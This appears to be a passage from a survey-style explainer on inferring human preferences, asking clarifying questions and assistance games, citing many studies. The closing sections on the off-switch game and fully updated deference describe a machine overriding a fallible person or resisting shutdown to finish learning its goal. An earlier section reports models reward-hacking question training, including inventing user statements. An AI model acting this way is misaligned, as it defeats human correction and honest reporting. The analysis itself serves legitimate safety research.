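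Psychology can supply assumptions. The most studied example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides a future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures their impatience. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so they would rather have $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth $3.44 today and the second $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, never causes such reversals.

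Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a bias toward immediate rewards into a program that infers preferences from the routes people take to lunch. A naive diner sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated diner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The detour is evidence that the diner prefers the café, because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to make it.

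In one test, a diner went to the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The program by Evans and colleagues assigned a 59% probability to the diner preferring the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the diner preferred the café.

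These numbers are close to 50%, and because the diner is fictional, there was no true preference to check them against. Still, the test suggests that the program handles ambiguous behaviour much as people do. In another experiment, participants weren't told what the diner knew, and they mentioned temptation less often than other explanations. Some thought the diner had taken the long route to reach a noodle shop, not knowing it was closed. An assistant that infers preferences therefore has to consider a person's beliefs as well as their biases.

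Even with a correct model of a person's bias, their behavior doesn't fully determine what they want, as Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the later benefits 30, and going home 0. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't go, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy it.

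Now suppose the assistant knows that the person is naive and knows exactly how they discount. The behaviour still fits two different people, here with some noise in their choices and β at 1:

| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Chance of buying | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of exercising after buying | 27% | 27% |
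| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments with a definite end, any true reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the observed person but would lead a consistent discounter to act differently. The exception is when the consistent discounter gives the next step exactly the same weight as the observed person does. One of the main reasons to model the bias is to help people act as they would without it, and behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine how they would act.

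### When the behavioural model is wrong

Any model of a person will be wrong somewhere, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small worst-case biases that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But they also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and they support this with tests on simulated and human data. Under those conditions, making the model of human behavior more accurate would reliably improve inference.

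Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and Bhatia measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. A reward of 0.01 for salad and 0 for a burger is numerically very close to the reverse, yet the two express opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer paper adds that a slightly wrong discount rate, or a slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions, can also cause very large errors.

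These results show what can go wrong, but not how often it will with real people. The experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) are more encouraging. Wrong models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Biases can even help an observer who knows about them. In one example, a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever reward they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk to head for their favorite reward, so their choice reveals more about what they want.

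### Reading several kinds of evidence together

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating many kinds of behaviour as choices that reveal something about a person's rewards, even when the person doesn't think of them as choices. For example, someone who pushes a robot's arm away or switches the robot off could have let it continue, so either action is evidence about what they want. The same Bayesian calculation can combine this evidence with demonstrations and comparisons.

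Alice's instruction to refuse requests for unhealthy food is the obvious evidence to add. Suppose she would give such an instruction with a probability of 20% if she values health but acts on impulse, and 1% if she cares most about convenience. If the two hypotheses started at even odds, the instruction makes the first 20 times as likely as the second, which no number of burgers could do. But the 20% and the 1% come from an assumption about how people's instructions relate to what they care about. Without such an assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs explain the instruction just as well as they explain the burgers.

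The assistant also needs to know what else Alice could have done. If the salad bar was closed, her choice of a burger is weak evidence of how much she values her health. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for inference.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity whenever each rules out something the other doesn't. But most sources from one environment leave similar ambiguities, so it helps to observe the person in different circumstances. For example, the person who wants to be fit would gladly pay for a treatment that gave the benefits of exercise without the effort, but the person who likes being a member wouldn't.

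### Learned models and people who are still learning

Researchers can try to learn a behavioural model from data instead of writing one by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested methods that learn the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties. These methods still need a starting point, such as tasks where the person's rewards are already known or an assumption that the person is close to noisily rational.

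More recent work considers people who are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. The assistant sees what they watch but not how much they enjoy it.

How much the assistant can learn depends on what it assumes about the viewer. Suppose it assumes only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing their best genre shrinks towards zero. It can then do almost as well as the viewer by recommending whatever they watched last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better the best genre is than the rest. Someone who has settled on thrillers might like comedies nearly as much or hate them, and the assistant needs to know which is true when they run out of thrillers.

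The assistant could instead assume that the viewer follows the noisy-choice model, choosing by their current estimates of how much they enjoy each genre, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. It can then recover the differences in enjoyment between genres from how often the viewer chooses each one. The assistant learns more under this assumption because it links how often the viewer chooses a genre to how much they enjoy it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results mathematically and don't test them on people. They also keep the true reward function fixed, so in their model a viewer's move from comedies to thrillers always counts as discovering an old preference rather than acquiring a new one.

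Language models may be able to supply some of the missing assumptions. In their training text, people often describe one another as tempted, careless or mistaken, so a model can reasonably infer that someone who keeps paying for an unused gym membership wishes they went. The inference depends on what people commonly believe about each other, and it may be wrong about this person.

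## Asking: which question to put, and when to act instead

An assistant that can't tell what someone wants from their behaviour can use preference elicitation, which means asking questions or offering choices to find out what they prefer. In preference inference, the assistant only has whatever behaviour it happens to see, but in elicitation it chooses which evidence to collect, so it can focus on what it is unsure about. Alice's lunches could never show whether she wants the burgers or just gives in to them, but asking "do you wish you ordered fewer of these?" might. Every question takes some of her time and attention, though, and if the assistant asked that one every day, she would be better off ordering lunch herself.

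### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve what the assistant does next by enough to repay the effort of answering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard formula from decision theory to language-model agents:

Net value of a question = V(after) − V(now) − c

V(now) is the expected value of the best action given what the agent already knows. V(after) is the expected value of the best action once the person has answered, averaged over the answers they might give. The burden the question places on the person is c. The agent calculates the net value, V(after) − V(now) − c, of each question it could ask. As long as at least one question has a positive net value, it asks the one with the highest and then recalculates. Otherwise, it acts.

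Suppose a booking agent is 60% sure that a traveller wants to fly from LaGuardia rather than JFK. The right booking scores 10, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. Booking LaGuardia now scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If the agent asks first, it will certainly book the right flight and score 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, booking now scores 9.5 on average and asking still scores 9, so it should book.

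The break-even point here is 90%, but it depends on the stakes. If the right booking were worth 100 and a question still cost 1, the agent should ask unless it was more than 99% sure. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure will therefore ask too much in some tasks and too little in others. The formula also assigns no value to information that wouldn't change the action, such as a preference for window seats when the flight has only one seat left.

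Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in the formula and tested the resulting method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each condition. It did less well when questions carried a large penalty. In one test with the largest penalty, it averaged −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With correct estimates, the method shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so the model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

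### Getting a language model to choose its questions

The simplest method is to tell a language model to interview the person. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-4, in a framework called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge, including edge cases. After up to five minutes, it predicted the person's answers to new cases in one of three domains: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a form should accept.

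The preregistered experiment had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. The researchers measured how quickly the model got better at predicting each person's answers. Interviews beat the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons, and yes-or-no questions beat them in all three domains. But each method had only 20 to 30 people per domain, so the researchers could establish significant advantages over the other methods only for articles and email addresses. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph.

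GPT-4 had no explicit way to compare one question with another here. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, added one. In each of their 150 shopping tasks, a simulated shopper wanted one of ten similar products, and the program worked as follows:

1. The language model proposes eight yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question, it judges which products would fit a "yes" and which a "no".
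3. The program asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty, on average, about the product.
4. It rules out the products that don't fit the answer and starts again.

After three questions, this program did better than the same language model did after four questions of its own choosing.

Reducing uncertainty can be a better goal than maximising the value of the next action when there is time for several questions. With ten equally likely phone cases, a question that splits them into five and five leaves five candidates, so a guess would then be right 20% of the time. A question about a single case has a 10% chance of finding the right one and otherwise leaves nine, so the overall chance of choosing correctly afterwards is also 20%. The formula therefore gives both questions the same value when it is applied only one question ahead, as in Dong and colleagues' method. But after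 the even split, three more questions are always enough to find the right case, while after the question about a single case it may take four.

People have too many preferences about how an assistant should explain things for it to ask about each one. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by learning which preferences tend to go together. They fit a small statistical model to full preference profiles, then use each answer from a new user to update the model's predictions about that user's other preferences. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, the system infers that they probably like formality and asks about formal definitions next, whereas if they want a conversational tone, it asks about humour.

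The system asked each simulated user five questions. It averaged 80.8% on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%, and needed 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions to reach the same score. On maths problems, that model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

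Most of the 80.8% came from knowing about people in general. Bose and colleagues also tried asking nothing and assuming that every user had average preferences, which scored about 75.5% across the four subjects. So five well-chosen questions added about five percentage points, and the questions from reinforcement learning did worse than asking nothing. Whether that gain is worth asking five questions depends on how much of a burden they are to the user, which the experiment didn't measure.

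### Do assistants ask?

When a request is ambiguous, most language models answer it anyway. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions like this. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and less often when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages. Yet when the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models flagged a majority of the ambiguous ones. They also flagged many clear questions, so they may be worse at recognising ambiguity than this suggests.

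Newer models also rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from complete requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". When both the goal and some details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

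This benchmark counts every immediate answer to a vague request as a mistake, which is too strict if questions burden the user. Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without naming a budget may be happy with three suggestions at different prices. The low rates show that models seldom ask, but they don't measure how often models should have asked.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate which missing facts matter. In one of its 43 planning tasks, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but the records don't show either deadline. Only the first deadline changes the best plan. For each missing fact, a solver calculates how much the agent could lose by planning without it, even with the safest plan available.

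Before submitting a plan, the three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't matter. In 58% of tasks, the first plan from the best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, couldn't be carried out. It had little trouble planning when it had all the facts. On a scale from 0 (an optimal plan) to 1 (an impossible one), its first plans then averaged 0.03, compared with 0.60 when it had to ask for the facts. On the large tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

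The rules made asking harder than it often is in practice. Operators answered only questions about specific things, so they didn't answer "any other constraints?", though a real dispatcher might well have. The models could still ask about the vehicles one at a time, but they showed little sign of working out which ones could affect the plan.

A model can reach a good final result despite asking poor questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models differed widely in the quality of their first plans but ended up with similar results after the operator rejected the bad ones. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore score the whole conversation in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, subtracting points for long messages and useless questions. They too found that models with similar final accuracy can differ substantially in efficiency and in when they stop asking.

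### Training that rewards questions

RLHF may be part of the reason models don't ask clarifying questions. Annotators usually compare single replies, and a question looks incomplete next to a full answer, even one based on a guess. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests letting annotators answer the question and see the model's next reply before they choose. In the paper's experiments, simulated users filled the annotators' role, and ties went to the direct answer. Compared with training on single replies, this method scored 4–5% higher on a measure that combines how many users got the answer they wanted with how few answers were wrong. It also made the models slightly better at judging when to ask.

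In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) train a model by simulating the next few turns of the conversation after each possible reply. They reward the reply for success at the task and for how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. On a separate set of questions, a small model trained this way asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training. It also asked more needless questions, failing to answer clear inputs directly 28% of the time, up from 10%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time.

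Telling a model to ask more is easier than retraining it, but it may not make the model more selective. Zhang, Bao and colleagues compared several approaches on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows how often each version asked a question:

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
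| Trained on good conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained on scored questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the instruction, the model asked about complete requests nearly as often as vague ones. The training in the last row scored each question by how much missing information it recovered and how good the final answer could then be. Both trained versions learned to tell vague requests from complete ones, at least with a simulated user who always cooperated.

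A model needs to know when to ask a question and how to use the reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that training on examples quickly taught models when to ask, but their final answers were much less accurate than their decisions about asking. The models often failed to use the reply properly.

Models can also learn to ask questions that merely score well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that models learned tricks such as putting several questions in one reply and presenting questions as lists of options, even when the training covered several turns. The reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate test fell. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the model trained with reinforcement learning made up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated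 user accepted them.

### When people can't give a good answer

The booking example assumed that every question carries the same penalty and every answer is right. In practice, people get tired of questions, especially repeated ones. In Wu and colleagues' study, one participant complained that an assistant told to be proactive "asked me the same questions over and over", and another complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. If the fifth question annoys someone more than the first, an agent using a fixed penalty will ask too many.

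Careless answers also make questions less valuable. Suppose the booking agent is 85% sure the traveller wants LaGuardia, but the traveller is half-reading the messages and answers correctly only 80% of the time. If they reply "JFK", there is a 0.15 × 0.8 = 12% chance that they want JFK and answered correctly, and a 0.85 × 0.2 = 17% chance that they want LaGuardia and answered wrongly. LaGuardia is still more likely, so neither answer would change the booking and asking would waste effort. With a careful traveller, the question would have been worth asking. With the careless one, the break-even point falls from 90% to 70%.

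Most of the experiments above used simulated users, who tend to be more forthcoming than real ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of human replies omitted the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator.

People can also answer carefully and still be wrong about what they will want. In the GATE experiment, one participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk", and later accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information about the person. Asking about made-up edge cases helps, because it is easier to judge an example than to think of every exception in advance. This works less well if the person has no view until the question prompts one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues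 looked for signs that the interviews had changed people's preferences and found none, but they compared groups, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Sometimes it is easier to act first and ask afterwards. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. When they did ask, they had usually done something already and wanted to check that it was right. A booking agent can do the same with a draft itinerary, because the traveller can fix a wrong guess with one short correction, but it shouldn't buy a non-refundable ticket before asking.

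## Cooperating under uncertainty: assistance games

In the methods so far, the machine watches the person or chooses a question, and the person just behaves or answers. But a traveller who knows that an agent is learning their habits can help it, for instance by mentioning that they only took the early flight because of a meeting. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the 2016 game in which only the person knows the reward at the start, accounts for this help. Researchers also call such models assistance games. The machine and the person share the same reward, so the machine has a reason to find out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to show it.

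### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the following parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- Two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the machine.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this person wants.
- R(s, h, a; θ), the reward that both players receive when the person does h and the machine does a in state s.
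- A rule for how actions change the state, a starting probability for each state and each θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The person sees θ at the start. The machine knows only how likely each value is. On every turn, both players see the state, act, and observe what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of this sum:

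R(s₁, h₁, a₁; θ) + γR(s₂, h₂, a₂; θ) + γ²R(s₃, h₃, a₃; θ) + …

In a kitchen, θ could be the recipe the person has in mind. Sharing a reward doesn't require the machine to share the person's tastes. If the person wants coffee, the machine's goal is for the person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

### Why one player's problem is easier

Suppose the person follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each θ. Then θ is the only hidden part of the world the machine faces, and the person's actions are clues to it. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker acts in a world it can't fully see. After each of the person's actions, the machine updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein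 and colleagues, 2025) calls this version of the game an assistance POMDP.

The machine doesn't need a separate rule for when to ask questions, because it evaluates asking with the same calculation it uses for its other actions.

Finding the best policies for both players at once is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this problem also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. But the coordinator doesn't know θ either, so it has to give the person an instruction for every possible θ. With three actions and ten possible recipes, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sets of instructions to consider on each turn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that removes this exponential factor, which is possible because the person already knows everything relevant. The method also works when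 the person sometimes makes mistakes.

The coordinator is only a mathematical device. Nobody can program a person to follow the best joint plan, so a real machine has to predict how its user will behave.

### Teaching, and noticing that one is being taught

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show when teaching is worthwhile. A person makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

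Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

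A machine that expects to be taught can learn more from the same behaviour. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call the person's teaching pedagogic and the machine's interpretation of it pragmatic. In their example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe doesn't learn from this that they want soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so the person probably wants soup. Only the pragmatic robot helps make the right meal.

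With four possible recipes and a simulated person who made few mistakes, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time. The success rate was 46% when the person ignored what the robot might infer and the robot took their actions literally. When the person was very erratic, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

These results assume that the two players interpret each other's signals in the same way, but there may be several consistent ways to interpret them. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Using the blue button to request the red object works perfectly well if both players expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

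### Correcting a robot in one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which pragmatic play is easy to compute, and shows that without pragmatic play the person can lose control over the outcome. A system is corrigible if people can correct it. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

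The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it only a 20% chance. The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone building the first shape would certainly do this, and someone building the second would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives:

P(first shape | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still favours the second shape, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side, which also completes the second shape. If the robot initially gives the first shape less than a one-in-three chance, the person cannot get it built. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person building the second shape on their own would still be indifferent between the two moves.

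A pragmatic robot also considers how each move would affect a literal robot that sometimes errs. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to put their block on top, because the literal robot would then know what to do next. A block at the side therefore indicates the first shape. The more rational the pragmatic robot assumes the person is, the more closely its confidence in the first shape approaches certainty, whatever it believed before.

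Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible play if every goal has its own distinguishing move and the person loses nothing by making it. The calculation then takes about as much work as planning with a known goal. Many tasks won't meet these conditions, since people often have to choose between signalling their goal and making progress on the task.

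The method also assumes that people choose strategically. Someone who wants the second shape and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will get the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot at least responds to what the person does, so the person can steer it. That is an advantage over the literal robot, but only for people who know or can discover how the pragmatic robot interprets their moves. The evidence so far consists of proofs and calculations for the block example, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn this.

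### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, typically with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point when either makes a correct change and lose a point when either makes a wrong one.

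The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but without the plan, the basic version contributed almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from. It depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even acting on a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that touching blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to leave them alone.

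They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped slightly. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. The shared reward removes that incentive.

AssistanceZero, their own method, separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game, these depend on the person's next action and on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For the goal, the network gives the probability of each block type at each position. The network also suggests promising actions and estimates the remaining reward. The search uses all four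 outputs, and its results help train the network for the next round.

The table shows average results with a simulated person on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

| | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating people. Real people finished 42% of a house in five minutes. Models trained purely to earn reward finished about 96%, and models that only imitated recorded players finished 13–18%. Models that combined imitation with planning came closest to real people, and Laidlaw and colleagues used one of this kind to train the assistant for their study with real players.

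Each player in that study built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an AI trained to imitate a human assistant, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed that when they corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

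This is good evidence that a machine can play an assistance game well with real people when the goal is definite. Every player had a definite goal because the game displayed the plan as a transparent blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the conversation completed it. Rewarding a coding assistant for passing hidden tests, for instance, would encourage it to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. They haven't tried this yet, and it would depend on simulated users, which Tang and colleagues found can be much more forthcoming than real ones.

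### The off-switch game

A machine's uncertainty about what people want can make it more helpful, and can also give it a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that is considering an action. The machine can act without permission, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

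Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The machine's options are worth:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to someone who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If they make the wrong choice 20% of the time, they allow 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. At a 40% error rate, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting.

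Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10. Deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time is worth only 8, so the machine gains 2 by overriding them, even though its only goal is to serve them.

When the stakes are equal on both sides, these results follow the rule that the machine should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine's best guess. If the machine is 60% confident, its guess is wrong 40% of the time, so it defers to anyone who is wrong less often than that. If it is 100% confident, it doesn't defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

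Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version for a person who never errs. Deferring to that person is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Deferring helps only if the person's choice depends on what is good for them. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never be better than the better of the other two options.

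Sometimes a machine should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine that is wrongly certain will also refuse to defer to an adult user.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the machine extremely uncertain, but it would then have little basis for choosing which actions to propose. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and this loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

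Later papers relax the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for a person who reasons imperfectly and loses some utility by sending messages. It concludes that a machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, though the 40% example shows that this uncertainty isn't always enough.

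The incentive to defer can also be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that may book a hotel worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the user would approve 90% of the time and the hotel would then be worth 45 on average. Neth points out that noisy communication could make the assistant mistake a yes for a no, or the reverse. In this example, if that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

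Neth also questions whether real machines would value learning as the theorem requires. A machine may prefer to avoid information if its decision rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes or allows for vague probabilities. Designers might have good reasons to want such rules. The robot that avoided lava, for example, planned for the worst plausible reward, but similar caution could weaken a machine's incentive to consult people.

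### A machine that has finished learning

Deference in the off-switch game depends on uncertainty, and learning reduces uncertainty. *Problem of fully updated deference*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into an objection to the whole approach:

1. A machine defers because the person knows something about its goal that it doesn't.
2. If so, the person's behaviour is evidence about that goal, and the machine can learn from it.
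3. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
4. A capable machine can foresee this. It may therefore resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then pursue the goal itself.

The fourth step in effect adds an option to the example above. The machine blocks its switch, finds out whether the action is good, and only then decides. If finding out is free and certain, this option is worth 6, the same as deferring to a faultless person. Deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time is worth only 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that the machine in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from what the person does with the switch.

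An obvious fix is to make the machine believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people, but a machine that believes this has little reason to think that people will serve the goal better than it could.

If the machine's conclusions are correct, the loss of deference does little harm, at least by the game's own standard. In the example, the person gets 6 instead of 4. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, similarly concedes that a machine that stops accepting correction may be acceptable if one is really confident that it can extract people's true preferences. The dispute is about a machine that finishes learning and is still wrong.

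*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so it asks. Once told "red", it has nothing left to learn and makes red paperclips. The essay includes replies from Russell, a co-designer of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.

Russell objects that the machine could reach this state only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except coloured paperclips. A machine that started with a broad range of hypotheses would gradually approach the truth, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. He adds that if the machine settled on a wrong goal that still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would be far better off than through their own efforts alone.

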